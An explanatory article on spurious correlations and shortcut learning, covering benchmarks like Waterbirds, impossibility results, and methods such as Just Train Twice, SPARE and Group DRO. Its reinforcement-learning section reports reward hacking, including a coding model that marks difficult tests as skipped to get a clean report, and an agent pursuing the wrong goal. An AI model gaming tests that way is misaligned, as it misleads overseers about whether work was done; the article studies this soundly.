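# Can detecting spurious correlations during training make models learn robust and aligned representations?

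## What is a spurious correlation, and why does training pick it up?

A machine-learning model can get the right answers in training by relying on a feature that merely tends to appear with them, such as the background of a photograph. It is an open question whether developers can detect this automatically during training and intervene so that the model's internal representation of its inputs still works when the feature no longer appears with the right answer. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from image classification.

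During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, which give the correct answer for each input. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but not in the conditions where the developers intend to use the model. The *intended feature* is the property they want the model to base its output on. A model takes a *shortcut* when it succeeds in training by relying on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many failures of neural networks under that name, including a network that recognises cows well in ordinary photographs but misses them on a beach, because most cows in its training data stood on grass. Other researchers write about the problem as "simplicity bias" or the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by responding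 to unrelated signals). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that researchers who use these different names seldom cite work outside their own circle.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had learned location. At least three rules solve the original task: judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the right answers on test pictures from the same source, so those pictures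 can't show which rule the network learned. Training couldn't single out shape either, because nothing in the data marked it as the intended rule. Theorists have formalized this limit as an impossibility result.

### Groups and the Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and much later work reuses it. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature of known strength, and the bird is the intended feature.

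Examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature form a *group*. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, contains 56 of the 4,795 training images. A *group label* records which group an example belongs to. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, on Waterbirds in the usual way. It scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the same kind of network scored 94.8% and 41.1%.

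In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues stress that they could arrange this only because they made the images themselves. A developer would normally set aside part of the training data for checking, and that part would have the same skew. According to Delzer and Bender, accuracy therefore looks high throughout model selection and testing, then drops after deployment, once the spurious feature changes or disappears.

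### Why average error can favour the background

*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation, means minimising the average error over the training data, without any step to discourage shortcuts. It can favour the wrong feature. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 images, half of each kind of bird, with the same 95% link between bird and background. One classifier uses only the background. Another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group, since some birds are small or hard to make out.

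| Group | Images | Background reader | Bird reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Average over all images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

The background reader makes 50 errors and the bird reader makes 100, so ordinary training favors the background reader, even though it is wrong about every bird in an unusual place. Combining the two does not help if each gives only an answer and no degree of confidence. When they disagree, the odds that the background reader is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about 2 to 1. The combination with the lowest average error therefore always gives the background reader's answer and makes the same 50 errors.

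Counting each group equally would reverse the ranking, with the bird reader scoring 90% and the other 50%. But this requires group labels, which people cannot write until they know what the spurious feature is. This is why researchers are interested in a *detector*, meaning any automatic procedure that flags examples, features or behaviour as signs of a shortcut.

Large networks can fit the exceptions as well. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had reached 100% on every group in training. According to Delzer and Bender, a network can easily overfit a handful of exceptions, which then do nothing to discourage the shortcut. When Sagawa and colleagues constrained the network too strongly for it to fit every training example, the trade-off from the worked example became visible in training. Average training accuracy was still 97.6%, but accuracy on the worst group was 35.7%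 in training and 21.3% in testing.

On the 1,000 images, the shortcut scores better than a classifier that looks at the bird. On other datasets the two may only tie. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from structural conflict, where the best-scoring predictor has to use the spurious feature. Its example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink markings around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous.

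D'Amour and colleagues repeated training runs, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differed on tests of particular behaviours. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Structural conflict alone does not explain these differences, because it should produce the same defect in every run.

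In the extreme case, *perfectly confounded data*, the spurious feature agrees with the label in every example. The stars and moons data are perfectly confounded, and so is Waterbirds without its two small groups. If the intended feature also predicts the label perfectly, relying on either feature gives the same average error, so something else determines which one the network learns.

### Simplicity bias

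Training seems to pick up spurious correlations largely because they are easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "Principle of Least Effort", a phrase from linguistics, and add that what is easy depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the quantity that training minimises and the optimisation method. Their star-and-moon network, for example, was fully connected. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

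*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made the idea precise enough to test. It defines a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. For example, a feature whose classes can be separated by one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in bands.

They then stacked pairs of images. Each image in one class joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. After training, they shuffled one half across the test images to break its link with the label. Shuffling the photographs left the outputs of four standard architectures essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. The networks had not used the photographs, although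 one of the same architectures reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs as input.

In a second experiment, on synthetic data, the networks could use one simple feature that was right 95% of the time or several complex features that were always right. They relied only on the simple feature and stopped at about 95% accuracy. When that feature was removed, they learned the complex features and reached 100%. So the preference for simplicity can lower accuracy even on data like the training data.

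It is less certain how far this carries over to natural images. Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim as a conjecture, which also depends on the hypothesis that spurious features in practice tend to be the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous account covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

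Some later work separates how well a feature predicts the label from its *availability*, roughly how readily a network picks it up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one, and that common vision architectures rely on non-core features of natural images more than the statistics alone would justify. However, networks do not always learn shortcuts before the true label, which is a problem for any detector that assumes they do. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical study with experiments on Waterbirds, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label early in training and another more slowly.

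### Encoding a feature and relying on it

The *representation* is the set of internal activations a model computes from an input, and the *readout* is the part of the model that turns those activations into an output. A feature is *encoded* if it can be recovered from the representation, for example by a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict one concept from the activations. A model *relies* on a feature if its output changes when only that feature changes.

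Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, build on this distinction between encoding a feature and relying on it. A bird classifier may encode the background without relying on it, in which case its label should stay the same when only the background changes. Likewise, a résumé-screening system may encode an applicant's gender, provided the score stays the same when only the gender changes. Shah and colleagues' shuffling experiments measured reliance in this sense.

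A "robust representation" can mean one that no longer contains the spurious feature, or one that contains both the spurious and intended features but has a readout that uses only the intended one. Either could give good worst-group accuracy, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell which one an intervention has produced.

Reliance on a spurious correlation is harder to establish outside the laboratory. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that reproduced a well-known X-ray classifier. One of the conditions it detected was collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray reveals the diagnosis. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team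 measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, the untreated patients for whom the condition can be fatal. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung images in the test set.

The gap suggests that the model relies on the drain but does not isolate the drain's effect, because it compares different patients, and the treated cases may have been easier to spot for other reasons. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in a medical model trained on images and text, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also inspected five images that had been automatically labelled as having no drain,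 and found drains in three of them.

### The same structure in reinforcement learning

Here, "aligned" means only that the model does the task for the reason its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, starts from the observation that models can produce right outputs for wrong reasons. It cites as examples an X-ray classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals and a game-playing agent that had learned the wrong goal.

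*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment with that agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Here the environment was CoinRun, a video game where the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The coin and its position were perfectly confounded in the training data, with the position corresponding to the background in the bird example and the coin to the bird.

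Raw success rates understate the failure because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This gap may reflect only a difference in skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that adding counterexamples to training greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, even when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and removed it by scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then found coins anywhere.

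*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, and Geirhos and colleagues counted it as a form of shortcut learning. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that learns to mark difficult tests as skipped. The designers reward a clean test report because they expect it to accompany working code, so the report is the spurious feature and working code is the intended one. Fel and colleagues trace both shortcuts and reward hacking to underspecification, where a model that solves the task and one that passes by reading the unit tests may earn the same reward.

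Moving the coin in a few levels worked because running to the right then earns less reward than finding the coin. Adding more coding tasks does not correct the model in the same way if skipping tests still earns the same reward as passing them.

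## Can a learning system tell a spurious feature from a real one on its own?

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that a learning system cannot, in general, tell a spurious feature from a real one if it has only inputs and their labels. Their result concerns data collected in several *environments*, such as different hospitals, regions or years. A spurious feature's link to the label can vary between environments, while an *invariant* feature's link stays the same. Definitions of invariance differ, and Lin and colleagues count the label's direct causes as invariant because the probability of the label given those causes stays the same unless someone intervenes on the label itself. A developer who wants a model to keep working in new environments intends it to use the invariant feature.

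### Two worlds that produce the same data

Lin and colleagues give an example with a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two features, A and B, that are also 0 or 1. Half the examples come from source 1 and half from source 2, but nobody recorded which. Two different worlds could have produced the data:

- A is the intended feature. It matches the label in 75% of examples at both sources, while B matches in 80% at source 1 and 90% at source 2.
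- B is the intended feature. It matches the label in 85% of examples at both sources, while A matches in 80% at source 1 and 70% at source 2.

| Share of examples | A intended, source 1 | A intended, source 2 | B intended, source 1 | B intended, source 2 | Sources pooled, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Only A matches | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
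| Only B matches | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The learning algorithm gets only the pooled data in the last column, which are the same in both worlds. It therefore returns the same classifier in both, and that classifier relies on the spurious feature in at least one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because the chance of choosing A is also the same in both worlds. A larger training set does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the last column.

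Ordinary training would favor B, which matches the label in 85% of the pooled examples. If the spurious feature later matches the label only 10% of the time, a classifier that uses B still scores 85% in the world where B is the intended feature, but 10% in the world where B is spurious.

Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, where A is the digit's shape and B its colour. In the commonly used version, shape is the intended feature. The team built a counterpart in which colour is the intended feature, and tested both with the spurious feature matching the label 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with EIIL, which uses an ordinarily trained model to infer environments, and with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same readout works best in every environment. Only IRM received the true environments.

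| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL depends on the first model having learned the spurious feature. When shape is the intended feature, this condition holds because ordinary training picks up colour. When colour is intended, the easy feature is the right one, and EIIL steers the classifier away from it. Traffic lights are an everyday example where colour is both easy to learn and intended. In the digit experiment, colour was also the better predictor, so the results do not separate the effect of ease from that of predictive strength.

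### Why the example generalises

The theorem says that for any such mixture of environments, there is another process that yields exactly the same data but in which at least one of the original spurious features counts as invariant. In the simplest case, with one invariant feature V, one spurious feature S and a label Y, the proof swaps the two features. It draws S first, then the label given S, then V given both:

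P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(V | Y, S) = P(V, S, Y)

The product is the original distribution, but S is now the direct cause of the label.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reached a similar result for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. In their example, the intended and spurious parts of a graph each match the label in 80% of the pooled data, so an algorithm could not tell from that data which part is spurious.

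These results rule out a general guarantee, but a method may still work on a particular dataset. Lin and colleagues attribute the successes of existing methods to assumptions that happen to suit the data, and ask researchers to state those assumptions openly.

### What the extra information has to supply

Lin and colleagues then ask when extra information is enough to tell spurious features from real ones. Suppose each example comes with an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ uses Z to sort the examples into environments. The training method searches for features on which one shared classifier does as well as separate classifiers fitted to each environment. At the same time, it chooses ρ to make any performance gap between the shared and separate classifiers as large as possible, which penalizes unstable features.

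Let H(Y | X) be the lowest expected loss that any classifier can reach when it predicts Y from X. With the usual loss for classification and a sorting that puts each example in exactly one environment, this is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows X. The method needs two conditions:

1. *Invariance preserving:* H(Y | V, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | V) for every ρ. For someone who already knows the invariant features V, the environment adds nothing about the label.
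2. *Non-invariance distinguishing:* for every spurious feature S, there is some ρ and some constant C > 0 such that H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, ρ(Z)) ≥ C. At least one way of sorting the examples must expose a change in the link between S and the label.

In the two-world example, a record of the source would meet both conditions. If A is the intended feature, knowing the source leaves the uncertainty about the label given A at 0.811 bits but lowers the uncertainty given B from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. If B is intended, the uncertainty given B stays at 0.610 bits and the uncertainty given A falls from 0.811 to 0.802 bits. Knowing the source is therefore enough to identify the spurious feature, although these differences are small and would take many examples to measure.

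Under further technical assumptions, the conditions are necessary and sufficient for this method, but other methods might need different conditions. The main proof treats the features as separate inputs that an algorithm can keep or drop. Lin and colleagues extend it to linear mixtures of features, but they have no guarantee for the nonlinear representations that deep networks learn.

Perfectly confounded data cannot meet the second condition, because H(Y | S) is already zero and no sorting can lower it. A record of when or where someone made each picture of stars and moons would therefore not help. The developers would need pictures in which shape and location indicate different labels.

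The first condition limits what an algorithm can achieve by creating its own environments. If the sorting can depend on the label, the algorithm could put every example labeled 1 into one environment. The environment would then reveal the label, and even the intended feature would look unstable. Lin and colleagues show that the same problem arises when a method can assign each example its own weight, as EIIL does.

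### Where the information can come from

Many methods assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn, so they treat the mistakes of a quickly or weakly trained model as a sign of the shortcut. The digit experiment shows how this assumption can fail. Chen and colleagues make the related assumptions that the link between each spurious part and the label varies across environments, and that the two parts differ consistently in how strongly they are associated with the label. They argue that these assumptions rule out Lin and colleagues' counterexample. However, B is the better predictor at every source in both worlds above, so both worlds meet the assumptions and still produce the same data. Chen and colleagues' method can therefore only choose between the worlds through its helper model, which must be prone to pick up features that shift.

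Generating new data from a wrong guess about which feature is spurious can make the problem worse. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the intended part of each graph matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious part 85%. If an algorithm confuses the two and recombines them to make new graphs, the intended part matches the label 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the spurious part still matches it 85% of the time.

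Developers can also compare data sources, or environments, provided that the spurious correlation differs between them. If doctors at every hospital insert chest drains equally often, comparing hospitals will not expose a model's reliance on the drain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a linear model that no amount of data identifies the invariant features if the spurious correlation is identical in all environments. When the correlation varies, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number. Their general guarantee requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, although fewer can suffice when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

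Even when the data sources differ enough to reveal the invariant feature, finding it may be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where exhaustive search would find the feature from a manageable amount of data, but any fast algorithm for finding it would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. This is a worst-case result and depends on that assumption.

Sorting training examples by an unsuitable variable can work less well than using no auxiliary variable. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data collected outside Africa, then tested them in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, and EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, scored 64.8%. Sorting the examples by location gave 66.1%, but sorting them by climate gave only 62.5%. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps to predict the land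 cover, which violates the first condition.

Group labels give more direct information, but only about the features that someone thought to label. Delzer and Bender note that many correction methods need these labels for at least a representative subset of the data, and that labelling by hand quickly becomes impractical as datasets grow. When they generated the labels automatically with a procedure called SpRAy, the labels were often less accurate and the corrections usually weaker. They also warn that such a procedure may pick up features that accompany a class by chance.

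Labels for other properties can partly substitute for labels of the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier, without gender labels, to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits where smiling was spuriously linked to gender. With one other annotation as auxiliary information, its accuracy under the worst test conditions was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven, including hair colour and eyeglasses, it was 67.3%. IRM, which used environments based on gender, reached 75.0%.

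Even a label for the spurious feature does not show how that feature relates to the task. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) describes a method that uses a background label for each training image. The method assumes that the background and the correct answer are correlated but that neither affects the other. If this assumption is false, removing the background's influence may remove information the model needs.

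Pretrained models might supply some of the missing knowledge, such as that a bird's body matters and the water behind it does not. But these models also learned from correlations. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of an image generator that might return mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men in suits for "CEO". A detector built on such a model could wrongly classify gender as a defining feature of a nurse.

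Finally, a person can describe the shortcut. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the description must include the causal relationship between the data and the label, as well as the feature's name. Suppose a developer wants a text classifier to ignore some property of a review. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and a hidden common cause links the property to the label, predictions should be independent of the property overall. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the wording, predictions should be independent of the property among reviews with the same rating. These requirements generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one may leave the classifier relying on the property or discard useful information.

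### Is "spurious" a fact about the data or about the use?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a shared cause, without one variable affecting the other. By this definition, spuriousness depends on how the data arose, not on their intended use. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) also defines it without reference to a purpose, as an association between a class and an attribute that is not predictive of that class. But the attribute does predict the class in the training data, so the definition only makes sense if "predictive" refers to some other set of conditions.

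Another proposal uses only the data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines a claim by Gardner and colleagues that, in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious because context can reverse what a word contributes. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. The claim treats both correlations as spurious, even though replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

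The test can also miss words that matter. Suppose reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. Then neither the verb nor the adjective alone correlates with the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

Bell and Wang go further and argue that what makes a correlation spurious is "rarely a property of the data itself". They reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it failed to generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or was not one a person would use (53). Some papers gave several reasons.

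Bell and Wang's examples also count against the purely causal view, though a survey of how researchers use a word does not show that they use it well. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so brightness could predict the tides fairly well even though neither causes the other. They also discuss a photograph of an angler holding a fish, from a dataset whose labels include "tench" but not "angler" or "person". The man is irrelevant only because of those labels, and someone sorting holiday pictures would see him as the subject.

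*Counterfactual invariance* combines the two views. Veitch and colleagues write X(s) for the input as it would have been if some property had taken the value s. A model f is counterfactually invariant to that property if, for all values s and s′,

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′))

In other words, the model does not rely on the property. This requirement is exact once someone has chosen the property, but Veitch and colleagues call that choice a "problem-specific judgement". For instance, whether a model that predicts film ratings should be allowed to use the genre depends on the application.

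The choice can be wrong even when the correlation looks like an obvious shortcut. In benchmarks that ask whether one sentence contradicts another, negation words often predict the answer. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, attribute this to the crowd workers who wrote the examples, since the pattern is absent from more natural text. But adding or removing "not" can also change the correct answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that features that can affect the correct answer in this way are more common in language tasks than those that can't, and that training shouldn't aim to make models fully invariant to them.

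Checking invariance is also difficult. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved that satisfying the statistical independence implied by invariance does not limit how far a model can be from invariant. For example, a classifier might give a positive output for half of all comedies and half of all romances. That could happen if genre made no difference, or if changing the genre reversed every output. Developers can tell these cases apart by editing the genre and rerunning the model, but only if they already suspect genre and can change it without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not guarantee invariance, but report that enforcing independence worked well in their text classification experiments.

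The impossibility theorem does not assume that spuriousness depends on how a model is used. Lin and colleagues define invariant features by cause, without reference to anyone's wishes, and a learner still cannot identify them from the data. If the use matters too, even a complete record of environments may not be enough. Bell and Wang describe a stable pattern in which online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups do predict toxicity. A classifier that relies on these mentions can flag harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Comparing websites or years would not expose a correlation that held in all of them, so someone would have to decide that the model should not use it.

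## Can the course of training reveal the examples that break a shortcut?

A network that takes a shortcut often learns examples that fit the shortcut before those that contradict it, such as waterbirds on land. The order and manner of learning can therefore reveal many of these *counterexamples* without group labels, if the training data contain any. Most methods of this kind train a first model in the ordinary way, use its behaviour to guess which examples are counterexamples, and then train a second model with more weight on those examples.

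### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reduced the recipe to two ordinary training runs. The first run stops early, after a set number of *epochs* (passes through the training data), before the network has had time to memorise the exceptions. The training examples that it still misclassifies form the error set E. A second model then minimises

λ × (sum of the losses on examples in E) + (sum of the losses on all other examples)

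where the loss is the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer on one example. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues stopped the first run after 60 epochs and set the upweighting factor λ to 100, so each misclassified image counted as much as 100 others.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on the celebrity portraits. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on the portraits. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using validation images labelled by group. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%.

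The error set only roughly identified the images that break the shortcut. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Just over half of the set was waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misclassified these because waterbirds are rare, at 23% of the training images. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between labels. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by less than a point. The error set therefore seems to help by estimating which groups need more weight, and the particular images in it hardly matter.

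Timing matters more. Worst-group accuracy was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and dropped when it was much shorter or longer. Updating the error set during the second run could also reduce accuracy, which was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs but 77.1% with one every 10.

### Separating groups in the first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out why groups come apart early. They analysed a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Each input is the sum of an intended feature of strength c, a spurious feature of strength s, and noise. Early on, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the following quantities:

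- Intended feature: c² × (share of the training examples that have the label).
- Spurious feature: s² × (share that have the feature and the label, minus share that have the feature and the other label).

The earlier example has 1,000 images, half of each kind of bird, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them. The first share is 0.5 and the difference is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. The output for a waterbird on water therefore grows as 0.5c² + 0.45s², and the output for a waterbird on land grows as 0.5c² − 0.45s². The outputs for the two groups diverge even though the groups have the same label, and they diverge faster if the background is a strong feature.

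Yang and colleagues' SPARE clusters the examples of each class by the model's output after one or two epochs. A second training run then draws examples from small clusters more often. SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on the celebrity portraits, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues still chose the epoch for clustering by checking the clusters against group-labelled validation images.

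The gap was wider on UrbanCars, a set of images of city and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. SPARE scored 76.9% and Just Train Twice 55.8%. Yang and colleagues found that Just Train Twice missed many counterexamples and had to weight the few it found heavily, which could strengthen one spurious correlation while weakening the other. When its first run lasted one epoch, an unusual background lowered the final model's accuracy by 8.1 points and an unusual object lowered it by 13.3. When the first run lasted two epochs, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

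Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE without group labels on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. SPARE grouped the images, and the researchers looked through the clusters from a few early epochs and noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects. Retraining on SPARE's clusters raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%.

The theory explains why a strong, predictive feature splits the data early, but it does not show that the feature is spurious. SPARE could therefore fail in the same way as EIIL did on the digits where colour was the intended feature.

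### Ranking examples by how spurious they are

Clustering treats all the examples in a cluster alike, although some may fit several shortcuts and others only one. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the examples instead. In its hypothetical training set, cows mostly stand on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. A network first learns to classify the images by their background. If training then drops the images it has learned, the network has to use the lighting to classify the rest. It has to learn the animals themselves only once the images it can classify by lighting are dropped too.

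In each epoch, Sebra removes the examples for which the network's probability for the correct label has passed a threshold, and adds them to the ranking. It gives more weight to the easiest of the remaining examples so that the network learns one shortcut at a time.

Kappiyath and colleagues tested Sebra's ranking on UrbanCars, where the correct order runs from images that fit both spurious correlations to images that fit neither. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking the examples by when ordinary training learned them scored 0.12. Removing examples once they were learned raised the score to 0.79, and the extra weighting raised it to 0.85. So with two shortcuts, the order in which ordinary training learns examples is a poor guide, and Sebra gets a useful order by changing how the network trains.

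The second model learns similar representations for images of the same class that have different ranks, since these images are less likely to share a spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 33.2% to 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of a method that used labels for both spurious features. Kappiyath and colleagues tuned Sebra on a small validation set that also had these labels. The ranking depends on the assumption that harder examples contain fewer spurious features. An image of a cow on grass would get the wrong rank if the cow were hard to recognize for some other reason.

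### Testing a finished model

Once a large network has memorised the counterexamples, its training loss is near zero on every group, so the loss no longer distinguishes the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) proposes checking instead whether blurring an image changes the network's answer. The network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as the background, but has to fit the counterexamples one by one from their details. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it should change the answer more often for counterexamples.

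The test runs the finished model on each training image and on a blurred copy, and flags the image if the predicted label changes. Splitting the two kinds of bird into flagged and unflagged images gives four guessed groups. Kumar then retrains the network from the same starting point, drawing equally from the four groups. Neither step uses group labels or requires anyone to choose a stopping epoch.

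| Group | Training images | Flagged | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, guessed groups | Test accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

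Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. The test found 70.4% of the counterexamples, but only 169 of the 462 images it flagged were counterexamples, and the other 293 diluted the correction. Retraining with the true groups would draw a quarter of the images from each group. When the groups are guessed, about 13% of the images drawn are waterbirds on land and about 9% are landbirds on water, which may be why accuracy on landbirds on water improved so little.

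Kumar presents this as a first observation. It comes from one dataset, with one training run per method, one blur strength, and no direct comparison with other ways of guessing groups. The starting point was also low compared with Liu and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary training scored 72.6% on the worst group.

### Two ways to use the groups

The simplest way to use groups, guessed or true, is to draw from them equally, as Kumar did. Another is to minimise the loss on whichever group currently does worst. Sagawa and colleagues call this *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO. It looks for the model settings θ that minimise

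max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

On the 1,000 images, Group DRO would choose the bird reader over the background reader, because the bird reader scores 90% on its worst group and the background reader scores 0% on its worst group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it takes an example, multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network on that example, scaling the update by the group's weight.

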